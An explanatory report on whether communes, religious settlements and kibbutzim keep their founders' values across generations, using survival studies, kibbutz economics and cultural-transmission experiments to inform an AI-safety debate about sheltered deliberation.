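# Do isolated communities that deliberate over generations keep their founding values?

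## What it means to keep founding values

People start communes, monastic orders and religious settlements to live by values they have stated in advance. Many of these communities have tried to pass those values on to children and later recruits, some while living on remote land or under a rule that limits contact with outsiders. Do people who live apart like this, and settle things mostly among themselves, still hold their founders' values after several generations? If not, what happened to those values?

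People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety have recently taken an interest in this question. Some of them propose that what a very powerful AI should value be decided by people, simulated people or other AIs who deliberate in safety, with a great deal of time and no outside pressure. Nobody has tried this, and closed communities are the closest historical comparison.

The trial bears on a disagreement between the AI researcher Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, who has written about these problems for years. In *decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021), Christiano argues that competition pushes people toward whatever ideas help them win, and that humanity should have the time and safety to work out what it wants while AI systems do the competing. Dai replied that today's habits of good reasoning may have spread largely through conquest and the fear of it. He suggested that without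 that pressure, a society's standards of reasoning could drift at random, as fashions in clothing do. Dai thinks bad deliberation could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guesses that about 10% would be lost to failures the wisest living people could avoid, and another 10% to harder ones. Christiano saw little empirical support for widespread permanent backsliding, and Dai agreed that he had no direct evidence of it. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has since taken Dai's side more firmly, claiming in the *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025) that slack, or relief from competition, produces drift in practice.

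### Values, isolation and deliberation

A community's founding values are the aims and rules its founders stated and the reasons they gave for them. Not every village has such values. Cardiff Metropolitan University's *10 Criteria for Intentional Community* requires that a community be founded deliberately and that membership be a conscious choice, even for people born into it. The group must also see itself as separate from its surroundings and be self-contained enough that most members could spend their whole lives in it.

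Isolation means restricted contact with outsiders. A group can restrict, to varying degrees, the movement of people, the flow of information, trade, or its exposure to competition for members, money and land. The Twelve Tribes, a Christian movement that began in a Tennessee coffeehouse in 1972, tightly controls what its children learn but trades a good deal with outsiders. *The Evolution of American Spiritual Communities, 1965–2009* (Miller, 2010) recounts that its members moved together to a town of about a thousand people in the far north of Vermont, and that they teach their children at home. They also run restaurants and shops, and the movement has grown into dozens of communities on four continents.

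Deliberation here means that members give one another reasons for and against a rule or an aim and then act on the result. Leaders' decrees and unexamined habits do not count as deliberation.

### Five things that can happen

Miller, a historian of American communes, sorts communities into those that continue with little alteration, those that continue with large modifications, and those that dissolve. These categories are useful for describing how much a community changed, but judging whether a change was good by the founders' own standards requires different ones.

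- Fidelity: later practice and belief closely match the founding values.
- Value drift: the community's values change in a way that its founders' own standards of good reasoning would not endorse.
- Endorsed change: the values change for reasons that the founders accepted or would have accepted.
- Fragmentation: one community divides into several, which hold different versions of the founding values.
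- Ossification: members keep the letter of a rule after they have forgotten its purpose, or after the rule has stopped serving it.

The hard part is telling drift from change the community endorses, as an invented case shows. Forty families settle a valley and agree that the common store will give every household the same ration of grain. They write down that the rule is meant to stop anyone from gaining power over a hungry neighbor. They also agree to change rules only in open assembly, after hearing from the people a rule hurts. Eighty years later, the store gives more grain to large households and to the sick.

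Suppose a community's founders called for equal grain rations, and their descendants now distribute grain by need. The rule has changed, but its purpose may not have, since rations by need could keep neighbors out of one another's debt better than equal rations did. Comparing ways of reasoning requires knowing how the change came about. If the assembly went through the store's books, heard from families of nine who had been borrowing from families of three, and voted, the founders would have recognized the argument, and the change is an endorsed one. But suppose the storekeepers began by slipping extra grain to their cousins, who happened to have large families and sick parents, and a later generation grew up with the custom and came up with a charitable explanation for it. Then the change is drift, even though the portions are the same.

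Other outcomes were possible in the valley. If most families had come to live off private workshops, and the store had kept handing out equal sacks while people fell into debt for tools and cloth, the rule would have ossified. If half the assembly had moved across the ridge rather than accept the vote, and both halves had still sworn by the founders' charter, the community would have fragmented.

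The English theologian John Henry Newman faced the same difficulty in the 1840s, when he tried to explain how Catholic teaching in his day could differ so much from that of the early Church and still be the same faith. *Genuine Developments Contrasted with Corruptions*, a chapter of the essay he first published in 1845, lists seven marks of a faithful development. It keeps its type and its principles, can absorb new material, follows logically from what came before, is hinted at in early teaching, protects that teaching, and stays vigorous.

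For communities in general, the most useful part of Newman's argument is his distinction between doctrines, which grow, and principles, which stay the same and govern how the doctrines grow. An Epicurean and an ascetic can both believe that worldly goods pass away, but their different principles lead the Epicurean to enjoy those goods and the ascetic to give them up. Newman also warns against judging change by appearances. Augustus turned the Roman republic into a monarchy but kept the old offices, so the change looked small. When Diocletian later put on a diadem and set up a court, the change looked enormous but altered little. Newman also counts obstinate attachment to old notions, which is close to what this report means by ossification, as one cause of corruption.

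Newman was hardly neutral. *Development of Doctrine*, by the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales, reports that he wrote the book in six months to clear his way into the Catholic Church, that he came to prefer the more cautious word "notes" to "tests", and that some of the seven work better than others. Like Newman, people who say what dead founders "would have accepted" usually have a stake in the answer.

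A way around this is to look more at how values changed than at what they changed to. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop abstract, argues that human values are malleable and that only some changes in them are legitimate. One plausible test of legitimacy is whether the people who changed did so freely and could have stopped or turned back. The valley's assembly passes this test, and the children who inherited the cousins' custom probably do not, though this is debatable.

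Even when a change is clearly "endorsed," that shows only continuity with the founders, whose standards may have been bad. American followers of the Divine Light Mission, a movement that came from India in the 1970s, revered the teenage guru Maharaj Ji as a perfect master. In the early 1980s he ordered their communal houses closed. According to Miller, no one tried to remove him or reduce his authority. If the movement's standard of good reasoning was that the guru is right, then its members endorsed the closure, even though it ended their way of life.

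### Survival is not fidelity

Historians can date a community's end much more easily than they can measure its values, so scholars have often used duration to measure success. In a well-known 1972 study, the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter counted a commune as successful if it lasted 25 years, about one generation. Later scholars objected, including Wagner, who called the threshold arbitrary and proposed asking, among other things, whether a community had achieved its own goals.

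Rubin, Willis and Ludwig (2019), in *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities*, tried to apply that objection to living groups. They obtained usable answers from 215 communities, in most cases from one spokesperson each, and built a 13-question scale of satisfaction. A community's age had no significant relation to its score and accounted for less than 1% of the variation. This is weaker evidence about founding values than it looks, because the questions are about how the group makes decisions (whether the process is fair, whether it excludes some voices). A community could score well while pursuing aims its founders would have hated. The survey does show that long life and contented members are separate things. Rubin and colleagues add that some famously durable groups were immigrants who may have lasted because language and religion cut them off from their neighbors, whether or not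 the community was achieving what it intended.

The Farm, in Tennessee, shows how a community can last by giving up part of what it set out to do. Followers of the spiritual teacher Stephen Gaskin settled there in 1971 and held everything in common. The community grew to about 1,500 people. In 1983, with the shared economy failing, members voted to privatize it, and many hundreds left. About 200 people lived there when Miller wrote. He says that the distinctive spiritual path of the early days is "essentially nonexistent", but also that the core spiritual vision may be said to continue. Both can be true, depending on whether one compares rules or purposes.

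A community can also end while its members still hold its aims, so asking only whether it survived can miss values that lasted. In the Foundation for Intentional Community's *The Value of Community* (2017), Deborah Altus, a scholar of communal living, describes three women in Pittsburgh who set up a shared household and agreed to stay for five to ten years. They parted as friends after eleven, satisfied that they had done what they meant to do. The Amana Colonies of Iowa are a less clear-cut case. They gave up communal living in 1932, but the Amana Church survives, the Amana Society still owns land collectively, and people are still buried in the cemeteries in order of death rather than by family, an old expression of simplicity and equality.

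Pitzer (2019), in *The Theory of Developmental Communalism*, describes a "double jeopardy" for communal movements. A movement that treats communal living as an unchangeable commitment may fail to adapt, stagnate and die, along with its communes. A movement that adapts may do so well that it no longer needs communes and abandons them. Whether it has then kept its founding values depends on why its founders wanted communal life, for its own sake or as a means to something else, and founders did not always say.

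Members can also lose track of a rule's purpose. In *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton describes how this happens in bureaucracies and calls it the displacement of goals. An organization needs reliable conduct, so it trains its people to feel strongly about the rules, and in time they come to care about the rules instead of the purpose. His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Officials refused Balchen American citizenship because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence, although he had spent the time on an American ship and at an American base. Merton was writing about civil servants, but any community that drills its young in a rule runs the same risk, and can do so for a long time without endangering its survival.

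### The communities that left no trace

Nobody knows how many communities have tried. One survey published in 1998 counted 516 American communes founded between 1663 and 1963. *The Encyclopedic Guide to American Intentional Communities* (Miller, 2015), the fullest guide, lists about 3,000. Miller thinks the survey included only a fraction of American communes, and puts the total since European settlement in the tens of thousands. If that means at least 20,000, the guide covers at most 15% of them.

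Communities that broke up early are more likely to be missing from the record. Groups that lasted had time to build archives, publish books and receive visiting scholars, while a group that broke up after one winter may have left only a deed of sale. Drawing conclusions about all communities from those that lasted is survivorship bias. Miller's survey deliberately follows groups that survived in some form, and he estimates that hundreds, probably thousands, of others from the same period did not.

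Survivorship bias can make communities look either more or less faithful to their founding values than they are. Suppose fifty communes rewrote their rules and fifty refused to. If thirty of the rewriters last and only ten of the refusers do, a historian who can find only the survivors will conclude that three in four communes rewrite their rules. If the survival rates were reversed, the same historian would conclude that three in four keep them. To correct for this, one would need to know why the missing groups ended, and often the cause had nothing to do with values. The Shiloh movement, a network of more than 175 Christian houses, closed in 1989 after the Internal Revenue Service seized its Oregon land for unpaid taxes, so its closure is not evidence of whether its members had kept their beliefs.

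Witnesses are also self-selected. Altus interviewed people who had lived in communes in the 1960s and 1970s, and noticed that the most eager to talk were often those who had stayed the shortest time. Members write some of the scholarship on groups that endured, and they have their own reasons to find continuity with the founders. The Twelve Tribes may be the best recent case of a community keeping its founding values, since Miller judges that the movement is still much what it set out to be. But his judgment covers less than forty years, hardly more than a single generation.

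### How far the comparison reaches

No historical community matches the sheltered deliberators. Communes have to support themselves, and much of what changed them came from money and law. The Farm's vote followed a failing economy. In Washington state, land-use rules made it illegal for the Israel Family, by then a commune of about fifty people, to live together on their ranch. After years of conflict with the authorities, they went bankrupt and gave it up. If someone else guaranteed the deliberators' safety and upkeep, they would face none of these pressures, so in this respect the historical record probably overstates how much they would change. Real communities were also never fully closed. Miller points out that larger social currents such as feminism and environmentalism affect even the most insular commune, and those currents could have corrected errors as easily as they caused drift.

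Communities have also deliberated less than the comparison requires. All six groups Miller follows began under charismatic leaders. Among the existing communities that Rubin and colleagues surveyed, 72% said they decide by consensus and only 5% followed a single leader. But most of these communities are young, so they are poor evidence of how consensus affects a community over a century.

Communes and sheltered deliberators also differ in purpose. People mostly founded communes to live out an answer they already had, while sheltered deliberators would be there to find one. The hope is that their opinions would change in ways they endorse, so emerging after a thousand years with exactly the opinions they started with would be closer to a failure.

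The most awkward difference, which goes back to Dai's worry, is that sheltered deliberators would not have to survive beside rivals and neighbors. Every community that historians can study at length did so by keeping enough members, money and land. Communities whose thinking went badly wrong may have failed to keep these and disappeared early. The groups most like sheltered deliberators in this respect would be ones that went astray but had enough shelter to carry on, and there are very few of those to study.

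## Who joins, who leaves and what membership costs

A community's values can shift even if no member changes their mind, because people join and leave, and those who leave usually differ from those who stay. Most closed communities try to influence both who joins and who leaves. They ask a lot of anyone who wants to join, and many make it hard to leave.

### What a costly rule does

Communes that share food, money and work have to deal with free riders, who take from the common store but contribute little. If too many join, the hard workers get discouraged and some leave.

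One remedy is to make membership unattractive to unbelievers. Suppose that a year in a commune is worth 10 points to anybody, in meals, company and security, and that the commune requires plain dress, prayers before dawn and no alcohol. A believer minds these rules only a little. They take away 3 of her points, so she gains 7 by joining. For a man who is interested only in the meals, the rules take away 12 points, so he would lose 2 by joining and stays away. If the commune drops everything but the prayers, which take away 1 point for her and 5 for him, he joins too. Rules with no practical use can have this effect, as long as the burden of following them is greater than the value of membership for unbelievers and smaller for believers.

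The anthropologist William Irons applied costly signaling theory to religion, which he describes as a "hard-to-fake" sign of commitment. Richard Sosis, also an anthropologist, turned the idea into a simple graphical model in *Why aren't we all hutterites?* (2003). The Hutterites are a Christian people who live communally. Sosis used the model to explain why free riders stay out of religious groups even when the members do well, and how costly a ritual has to be to keep them out.

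Screening applicants can explain why one group is more cooperative than another, but not why some members of the same group give more than others. Ruffle and Sosis (2003), in *Does It Pay To Pray?*, argue that signaling can explain this. Neighbors see that a member who attends public prayer every day is giving up time he could use for other things, which gives them a reason to trust him. An older view, which goes back to the sociologist Émile Durkheim, is that praying together creates the bond between members instead of revealing it. The difference matters to a group that wants to keep its values, because screening works only on people who apply, while a bond could also hold people who were born into the community.

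Ruffle and Sosis describe work by the economist Eli Berman on Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, whose communities run networks of charity and mutual insurance. Government subsidies made membership more valuable, so it took larger sacrifices from members to keep free riders out. Men there study religion full-time until age 40 on average, much later than ultra-Orthodox men elsewhere. By this logic, a community whose upkeep outsiders pay for would have to demand more of its members.

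### Do costly rules make communes last?

Kanter's 1972 study of 30 nineteenth-century American communes set the 25-year standard of success. The communes that lasted had made more demands on their members, such as sharing income, worshipping together and giving up sex or alcohol. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, point out that every commune in her sample that reached 25 years was religious, although Kanter played down religion.

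Rubin and colleagues list several weaknesses in Kanter's method that the scholar Jonathan Andelson identified. Kanter counted a commune as celibate if it had ever been celibate, and she counted practices without measuring their strength. She also never tested directly whether communes with more of these practices lived longer. A further problem is that a commune that lasts fifty years has more time to adopt practices than one that lasts three. When the sociologist John Hall reanalyzed her data, he found two routes to commitment, a shared ethnic background and a shared belief in otherworldly powers.

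Larger samples showed the same pattern. Stephan and Stephan (1973) studied 143 communes that operated between 1776 and 1900, and found that 17% of the secular ones lasted ten years, compared with 63% of the religious ones. If communes failed at a steady rate, about 16% of the remaining secular ones and between 4% and 5% of the remaining religious ones closed each year. Sosis (2000) studied 200 nineteenth-century American communes and found the religious ones two to four times as likely to survive any given year. This ratio can only refer to the odds of survival or the risk of closing, since even secular communes usually survived a given year.

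These studies show that religious communes lasted longer, but not that demanding rules were the reason. To test the effect of rules, Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, used the historical records of 83 nineteenth-century American communes to note the rituals and restrictions that each imposed. They included only restrictions that members had to observe in public. Rubin and colleagues give uniform clothing, abstaining from alcohol, limited contact with outsiders and handing over possessions as examples. Religious communes with more demanding requirements lasted longer, but such requirements did not reliably help secular communes.

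Sosis and Bressler suggest that this is because nobody can verify or falsify the supernatural beliefs behind a religious rule. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge make a similar argument about rewards. Members of a secular commune can see whether they are getting the better life it promises them now, whereas religious communes "postpone potential failure until the next life". If this is right, a costly rule stays in force partly because experience cannot count against it, which helps a community stay faithful to its founders whether or not they were right.

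Bader and colleagues then challenged the link between religion and survival. They took 550 North American communes from the directories of a communities' association and tried to find out which of those active in 1995 still existed in 2000. They checked listings, newsletters and telephone directories, and finally wrote to last known addresses. They found out what had happened to 454 communes, of which 85, or 19%, had disbanded. Of the religious communes, 86% survived, against 78% of the others, but the difference was no longer statistically significant in a regression that accounted for other features of the communes.

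Land ownership, age and size did predict survival. Communes that owned their land had about two and a half times the odds of surviving. Each extra year of age raised the odds by about 8%, and a doubling of membership raised them by roughly 40%. (The article puts the effect of size at 60% for every 1% of growth, but this misreads a logarithm.) A joining fee, shared income, a rural location, shared meals and a recognized leader made no significant difference.

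Bader and colleagues concluded that earlier research had "almost invariably reached the wrong conclusion". Their evidence does not support so strong a claim. Missing answers cut the regression to 233 communes. If these failed at the same rate as the full sample, there were only about 44 failures from which to separate the effects of nine factors. In the raw figures, religious communes had about 1.8 times the odds of surviving that secular ones had. In the regression they still had about 1.5 times the odds, though this estimate was less certain.

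Comparing only communes of the same age may also account for some of the shrinkage. The religious communes in the sample were about three and a half years older on average. If religion helps communes through their first years, some of them are old because they are religious, and the comparison hides that benefit. The religious communes also survived better despite a disadvantage in land ownership. Only 37% of them owned their land, compared with nearly 58% of the rest.

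The two sets of studies also looked at very different groups. The directories leave out traditional monasteries and Hutterite colonies, which are among the most demanding communities in North America. By one estimate, another 700 communes declined to be listed. Any commune with a stated spiritual path counted as religious, even if it required little of its members. The closest proxies for strictness were the joining fee, income sharing and rural location, and paying a fee is very different from giving up alcohol and old friends.

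The results are compatible if a demanding way of life that members hold sacred helps a commune last, and religion as such does not. Sosis and Bressler's finding points to this, since costly rules were associated with longer survival only among religious communes. This is still a conjecture for modern communes, because Bader and colleagues had no data on how strict each group's theology was. They asked future researchers to collect some.

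### How leaving changes the average

Demanding rules affect who stays in a group as well as who joins. Members who begin to doubt find the same rules a heavier burden, so they have more reason to leave. This selective exit changes the group's average values even though nobody has persuaded anyone to think differently.

A hypothetical community has 100 adults, with twenty at each of five levels of commitment to the founders' rules: 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The average is 6. When the twenty adults at level 2 leave, the average rises to 7, though nobody's beliefs have changed. The remaining eighty raise 120 children. A third of the children are as committed as their parents, a third score two points lower and a third score two points higher.

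| Commitment score | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original adults | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| Adults who stay | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 7 |
| Their children | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 7 |

The children have the same average commitment as their parents, but their views vary almost as much as those of the original hundred. Ten of them are as lukewarm as the people who left. If the least committed fifth of the children also leaves, the average rises to about 8. After several generations the community could be far more zealous than its founders, even if no member argues for more zeal. This would be a drift from the founders' values if they thought their own level of commitment was about right.

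How far departures raise the average depends on how closely children take after their parents. If children instead fall halfway back toward 6, the average before anyone left, the children of the eighty average 6.5, and the community's average levels off after a few generations. From then on, the community needs new departures in every generation just to keep its average from falling. If a community were so isolated that nobody could leave, departures could not raise its average, and it would have to live with its doubters or win them over.

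Departures can also make a community less strict on average, because the strictest members may be the first to leave when it compromises. Others may leave for reasons that have little to do with belief, as happened in the kibbutz.

### The kibbutz loses its best earners

In its classic form, a kibbutz is an Israeli community whose members own everything in common and draw equal shares of its income, whatever work they do. Young socialist immigrants from eastern Europe started the first, Degania, in 1910, and most of the others date from the 1930s and 1940s. By 1995 there were 268 kibbutzim with about 120,000 members. Members were always free to leave, but they could not take a share of the property, since even their houses belonged to the kibbutz.

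The economist Ran Abramitzky explains equal sharing in the kibbutz as a form of insurance. In his account, people join or grow up in a kibbutz before they know how much they will be able to earn, and equal sharing protects those who turn out to earn little. But those who turn out to earn a lot can do better elsewhere. *The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky, 2007) models when they will stay.

Suppose half the members could earn 100 and half could earn 60, for an average of 80. If the common property adds 20 for each member, everyone can have 100, and the high earners lose nothing by staying. If it adds only 10, an equal share is 90, and the high earners would gain by leaving. The kibbutz must then either let them go or pay them 100 and everyone else 80. In general, high earners gain nothing by leaving an equal-sharing kibbutz as long as the property adds at least half the gap between high and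 low earnings for each member.

Equal shares also attract people who expect to earn little. Stanford Magazine's *Farm Report* reports that kibbutzim put applicants through long trial periods and that nobody would sit next to a shirker in the dining hall. The screening was imperfect, since Abramitzky found in *Testing Self-Selection in Migration* that people who joined from outside had earned less beforehand than people who did not join.

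Debt put this system under strain. In the decade before 1985, kibbutzim borrowed heavily to improve their dining halls and swimming pools and to enlarge members' apartments. The apartments had to be larger because parents wanted their children to sleep at home. Until then, children had lived together in children's houses, which were supposed to make them equal and teach them socialist values. The kibbutzim were therefore already giving up one founding practice, and paying for that change added to the debt that later threatened another.

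Inflation made the loans easy to repay until 1985, when the government introduced a drastic anti-inflation program. Loans then rose with the cost of living, and interest rates were very high. The Forward's *What Actually Undermined the Kibbutz* puts the movement's combined debt by 1989 at nearly $6 billion, or about $50,000 per member. Kibbutzim had always guaranteed one another's debts, but a new regulation ended this, and each had to live on what it had left. According to Abramitzky, that amount depended largely on luck, such as the exact timing of a kibbutz's loans.

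More than a fifth of kibbutz members left between 1983 and 1995, while all kibbutzim still shared equally. Abramitzky tracked them in a 4% sample of Israel's population that the national statistics bureau had matched across two censuses. Members who had finished high school were about 10 percentage points more likely to leave than those who had not, and a highly skilled occupation raised the likelihood by about 8 points. In the city, former members earned more than similar people born there. Wealthier kibbutzim lost fewer members, as his model predicts. How strongly a kibbutz voted for socialist parties was unrelated to how many members left.

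So who left the kibbutzim depended much more clearly on earning power than on belief. The finding that voting made no difference is not conclusive, because the voting data describe whole kibbutzim, and the individuals who left could still have been the less committed ones. *Review of: The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, which discusses Abramitzky's later book, also warns against generalizing from these twelve years to the movement's whole history.

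### Which kibbutzim kept equal sharing

Starting in the late 1990s, many kibbutzim began to pay members according to the market value of their work. Most kept a safety net for older members and those who earn very little, which they fund with a "kibbutz tax" on wages. Some departed only slightly from equality, while others became, in effect, ordinary neighborhoods with generous welfare.

Abramitzky compared 184 kibbutzim to see which had kept equal sharing. A one-standard-deviation increase in wealth raised the probability of keeping it from about 14% to 26%. Belonging to the Artzi federation, the more socialist of the two main secular ones, raised it from about 14% to 23%. Size made no difference, although one might expect people in small groups to watch one another more closely. Equality was weaker in kibbutzim with older members. Older members stood to lose from market wages, but they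 also depended on younger ones, who might leave if nothing changed.

He concludes that wealth mattered more than ideology. Wealth alone explains 14% of the variation in how equally kibbutzim share, ideology alone explains 6%, and the two together explain 17%. That supports his ranking but leaves more than four-fifths of the variation unexplained. He also measured ideology crudely, using only a kibbutz's federation and its members' votes in national elections. A better measure of what members believed about equality might have explained more.

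Few kibbutzim share equally today. Israel has about 270 kibbutzim, and Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues (2024), in *Can An Economic Crisis Shift Attitudes From Socialism to Capitalism?*, count 32 that never adopted market wages.

### Did the members change their minds?

Equal sharing could have ended because its supporters left or because they stopped supporting it. To find out which, Abramitzky and colleagues used election results going back to 1977 and surveys of thousands of kibbutz members from 1989 onward. Before the crisis, the kibbutzim that would later suffer most voted much like the others. Afterward, their members were more in favor of market wages, and right-wing parties gained two to three percentage points there relative to kibbutzim that had escaped the crisis. The difference in attitudes lasted more than twenty years, mainly among people who were aged 15 to 29 at the time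 of the crisis.

The survey analysis covers only people who already lived in the kibbutz during the crisis, so newcomers cannot account for the shift. Departures are harder to rule out. Repeating the analysis with only members without a university degree, who are less likely to leave, gave very similar results. This check does not address people leaving because of their beliefs, but such departures would probably have made the shift smaller. Anyone who wanted market wages badly enough could get them by moving to the city, which would have left the kibbutz more socialist. Many of the people who stayed therefore probably changed their minds.

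It is less clear whether this was drift or endorsed change. Many founders would have respected the procedure, which required an overwhelming majority for a reform. Members debated each reform for an average of two years before it passed. They also kept part of what the founders had wanted. After the reforms, support for equality fell, but support for mutual guarantee, the community's promise to look after anyone in need, held steady or rose, depending on the statistical method. Mutual aid was already a fundamental principle of the movement before the reforms, and in a survey from the late 1960s members ranked economic security second among the aims of the kibbutz, after building a just society.

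The argument for drift begins with the kibbutz debt crisis. Abramitzky and colleagues found no connection between how hard the crisis hit a kibbutz and any sign of its members' earlier beliefs, yet the severity of the crisis changed what members believed for decades. The founders probably would not have accepted that their grandchildren's views on equality should depend on when the kibbutz took out a loan.

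Members may still have learned something true from the crisis. The researchers suspect that people blamed equal sharing for slack work, and members did rate their kibbutz's work ethic higher after market wages came in. The debt, however, had more to do with interest rates than with laziness. According to The Forward, kibbutzim had about 2% of Israel's population in 1990 but produced 7% of its gross domestic product and 15% of its exports. The new outlook was also more than resentment of hard times, since members' trust in their leaders recovered when the banks and the government forgave much of the debt, but their support for equal pay did not. Members may have reached the decision in a way the founders could accept, but under pressures that had little to do with whether equality was right.

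### A game on religious and secular kibbutzim

The 16 religious kibbutzim came through the 1980s almost unharmed, and many of them still share equally. Abramitzky thinks their continued sharing fits his model's prediction for communities that kept their wealth. Ruffle and Sosis think religion may have contributed to that wealth by making members more cooperative. In 2000 they ran an experiment with 558 members of seven religious and eleven secular kibbutzim, matched as closely as possible for size, age, economic strength and degree of privatization.

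Each participant played once, at home, with an anonymous member of the same kibbutz. The two had access to an envelope of 100 shekels, then worth about $25, and each decided privately how much to take. If their claims totaled more than 100, both got nothing. Otherwise each player kept their claim, and the experimenters increased whatever was left by half and split it equally between the two. If one player took 20 and the other 60, the remaining 20 became 30, and they ended up with 35 and 75. As long as the claims stayed within 100, leaving a shekel in the envelope cost a player a quarter of a shekel and gave the partner three-quarters, so a small claim was a sign of cooperation.

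On the religious kibbutzim, men took 29.9 shekels on average and women took 33.7, while on the secular ones men took 30.1 and women took 30.5. Ruffle and Sosis attribute the difference between religious men and women to public prayer, which Orthodox Judaism requires of men three times a day but not of women. Religious men who went to synagogue every day took 27.2 shekels, while those who went less often took 33.1. How often women went made no difference to how much they took.

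Ruffle and Sosis also conclude that religious men are the most cooperative of the four groups, but the unadjusted averages for religious and secular men are almost identical. A gap of about 11 shekels appears only after statistical adjustments, some of which apply to secular members alone. The difference between men who pray daily and men who do not is more convincing, but it does not show that prayer makes people cooperative, because, as Ruffle and Sosis acknowledge, naturally cooperative men may be more willing to attend prayers.

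Every group was still more cooperative than residents of Israeli cities, who took 35.6 shekels when they played one another in an earlier experiment. Kibbutz members were generous only to fellow members, and took nearly the same amount, 35.2 shekels, when they played against city residents.

On the religious kibbutzim, people who had spent more of their lives in the community took more from the envelope. After adjusting for other differences, someone born there took almost eight shekels more than a new arrival. Men who attended synagogue daily were the exception, and Ruffle and Sosis suggest that regular prayer may counteract a natural loss of enthusiasm. But selection could produce the same pattern, because new arrivals had to choose the kibbutz and convince its members that they belonged there, and people born there did not.

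## How values are copied from one generation to the next

People born into a community learn its values from members who learned them from others. Values can be lost or altered each time they are passed on, even if nobody leaves, fights over the leadership or interferes from outside. Psychologists have simulated this process in the laboratory since at least 1932, when Frederic Bartlett published experiments in which people passed stories along a line, as in the game of telephone.

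*The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) describes experiments in which each person read a text, recalled it later and passed the recalled version on. The texts became much shorter and kept little more than the gist. English participants also dropped or replaced the supernatural events in Native American folk tales, which made no sense to them. Founding values could change in the same way, with the parts that newcomers find strangest being lost first. But in a later experiment by Barrett and Nyhof, ideas that broke a few everyday expectations were preserved better than ordinary ideas or merely odd ones. A ghost that thinks like a person but walks through walls is an idea of this kind.

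### A planted belief wears off

In a pitch-black room, a stationary point of light seems to move by a few centimeters. In 1961 the psychologists Jacobs and Campbell used this illusion to plant a false belief in small groups. People secretly working for the experimenters, called confederates, announced exaggerated distances, and the real participants went along with them. The experimenters then replaced one person at a time, starting with the confederates, and asked each new group for its estimates. The exaggeration shrank gradually. Mesoudi and Whiten report that it was still detectable about four or five replacements after the last confederate had left, and that estimates then tended to return to those of groups that had never included a confederate.

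Experiments of this kind count each replacement as a generation. In a small group, four or five replacements may be little more than one complete turnover of members, so the belief did not last long after the people who had heard it from the confederates left. Caldwell and Eve (2014), in *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution*, quote Jacobs and Campbell's conclusion that social influence alone cannot maintain an arbitrary tradition against "continuous spontaneous innovation in a natural direction", and that beliefs that do persist must therefore have some value to the people who hold them.

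Jacobs and Campbell's experiment with a point of light supports only limited conclusions. The participants could look at the light themselves every time, which pulled their estimates back toward normal, and nobody had given them a reason to believe the larger, planted estimate. When the sociologist Lynne Zucker repeated the experiment in 1977, she told participants that they belonged to an organization, and they passed on the planted estimate much more faithfully. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* presents a mathematical model that fits with her result. The model predicts that copying the majority, which was nearly all that held the tradition in place in Jacobs and Campbell's experiment, will not preserve a group's traditions against leanings that all people share. Norm reinforcement, which works through people's dealings with one another within and between groups,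 can preserve them.

### What helps a tradition last

Weick and Gilfillan followed up by giving groups strategies for solving a task. According to Caldwell and Eve, the groups faithfully passed on an effective strategy for several generations but soon abandoned a more complicated one. This suggests that even an arbitrary custom can last if it works and no easier alternative is available.

Caldwell and Eve tested what happens when people cannot easily tell how well a custom works. They asked 100 people, in twenty chains of five, to build the tallest tower they could from spaghetti and modeling clay, and paid them by height. Each builder saw photographs of the two previous towers. The experimenters built the first ones, using either a square or a three-legged design. They told half the builders that each tower would have to pass five minutes of structural tests before being measured. The tests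 never happened, but expecting them made it harder for builders to guess whether a new design would succeed.

Builders who expected the tests copied more. In their chains, the third, fourth and fifth builders, who had never seen the original towers, reproduced about 2.2 of the original's four features on average, compared with about 1.3 in the other chains. The researchers left out two chains whose members may not have believed in the tests. The square design led to shorter towers, but builders copied it as faithfully as the better design. Religious communes, whose members cannot check whether their sacrifices will be rewarded, may keep their rules partly for the same reason. But similarity to the original towers fell over time in both conditions, and chains of five builders are too short to show where it would have settled.

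In real communities, older members also explain the rules to newcomers. In *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties*, Baum, Richerson and colleagues had groups of four students choose by consensus between word puzzles on red or blue cards. A red puzzle paid each member 10 cents. A blue one paid 25 cents, but the group then had to wait one, two or three minutes, depending on the session. Every 12 minutes a newcomer replaced the longest-serving member, for 10 to 15 generations.

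A puzzle took about a minute to solve, so a group that always chose red could earn 120 cents per person in each generation. Always choosing blue would earn about 150 cents with a one-minute wait, 100 with two minutes and 75 with three. With the three-minute wait, all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation. With two minutes, red was the better choice and most groups favored it, but two of the six later shifted strongly toward blue. With one minute, blue paid a quarter more than red, but the groups showed only a weak preference for it and kept changing their minds.

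Members gave newcomers rules about how to choose, some accurate and some what the researchers call "mythology". The groups discussed their choices, agreed and taught newcomers, but they reliably settled on the better practice only when it was better by a wide margin. The advantages of one way of sharing grain over another are probably harder to see than a difference of a few dimes.

### Copying at random

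Variety can also disappear by chance, without any bias or mistakes in copying. Suppose each member of a new generation adopts the view of a randomly chosen member of the old one, and the community always has N members. Its diversity, H, is the chance that two members picked at random hold different views, where the same member can be picked twice. If the community is evenly split between two views, H is 0.5.

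In the next generation, there is a 1 in N chance of drawing the same person twice, and nobody disagrees with himself. If the draws produce two different people, each of them has copied a random member of the old generation, so the chance that they differ is the old H. On average, then, each generation multiplies diversity by 1 − 1/N, and after t generations

H(t) = H(0)(1 − 1/N)^t.

If children copy their values at random from their parents' generation, a community of 50 loses 2% of its diversity of values per generation and takes about 34 generations to lose half. A community of 500 takes about 346. At 25 years a generation, that is roughly 860 years for the smaller community and 8,650 for the larger. Chance copying is far too slow to explain why The Farm gave up its shared economy after twelve years, or why most kibbutzim gave up equal pay within two or three generations.

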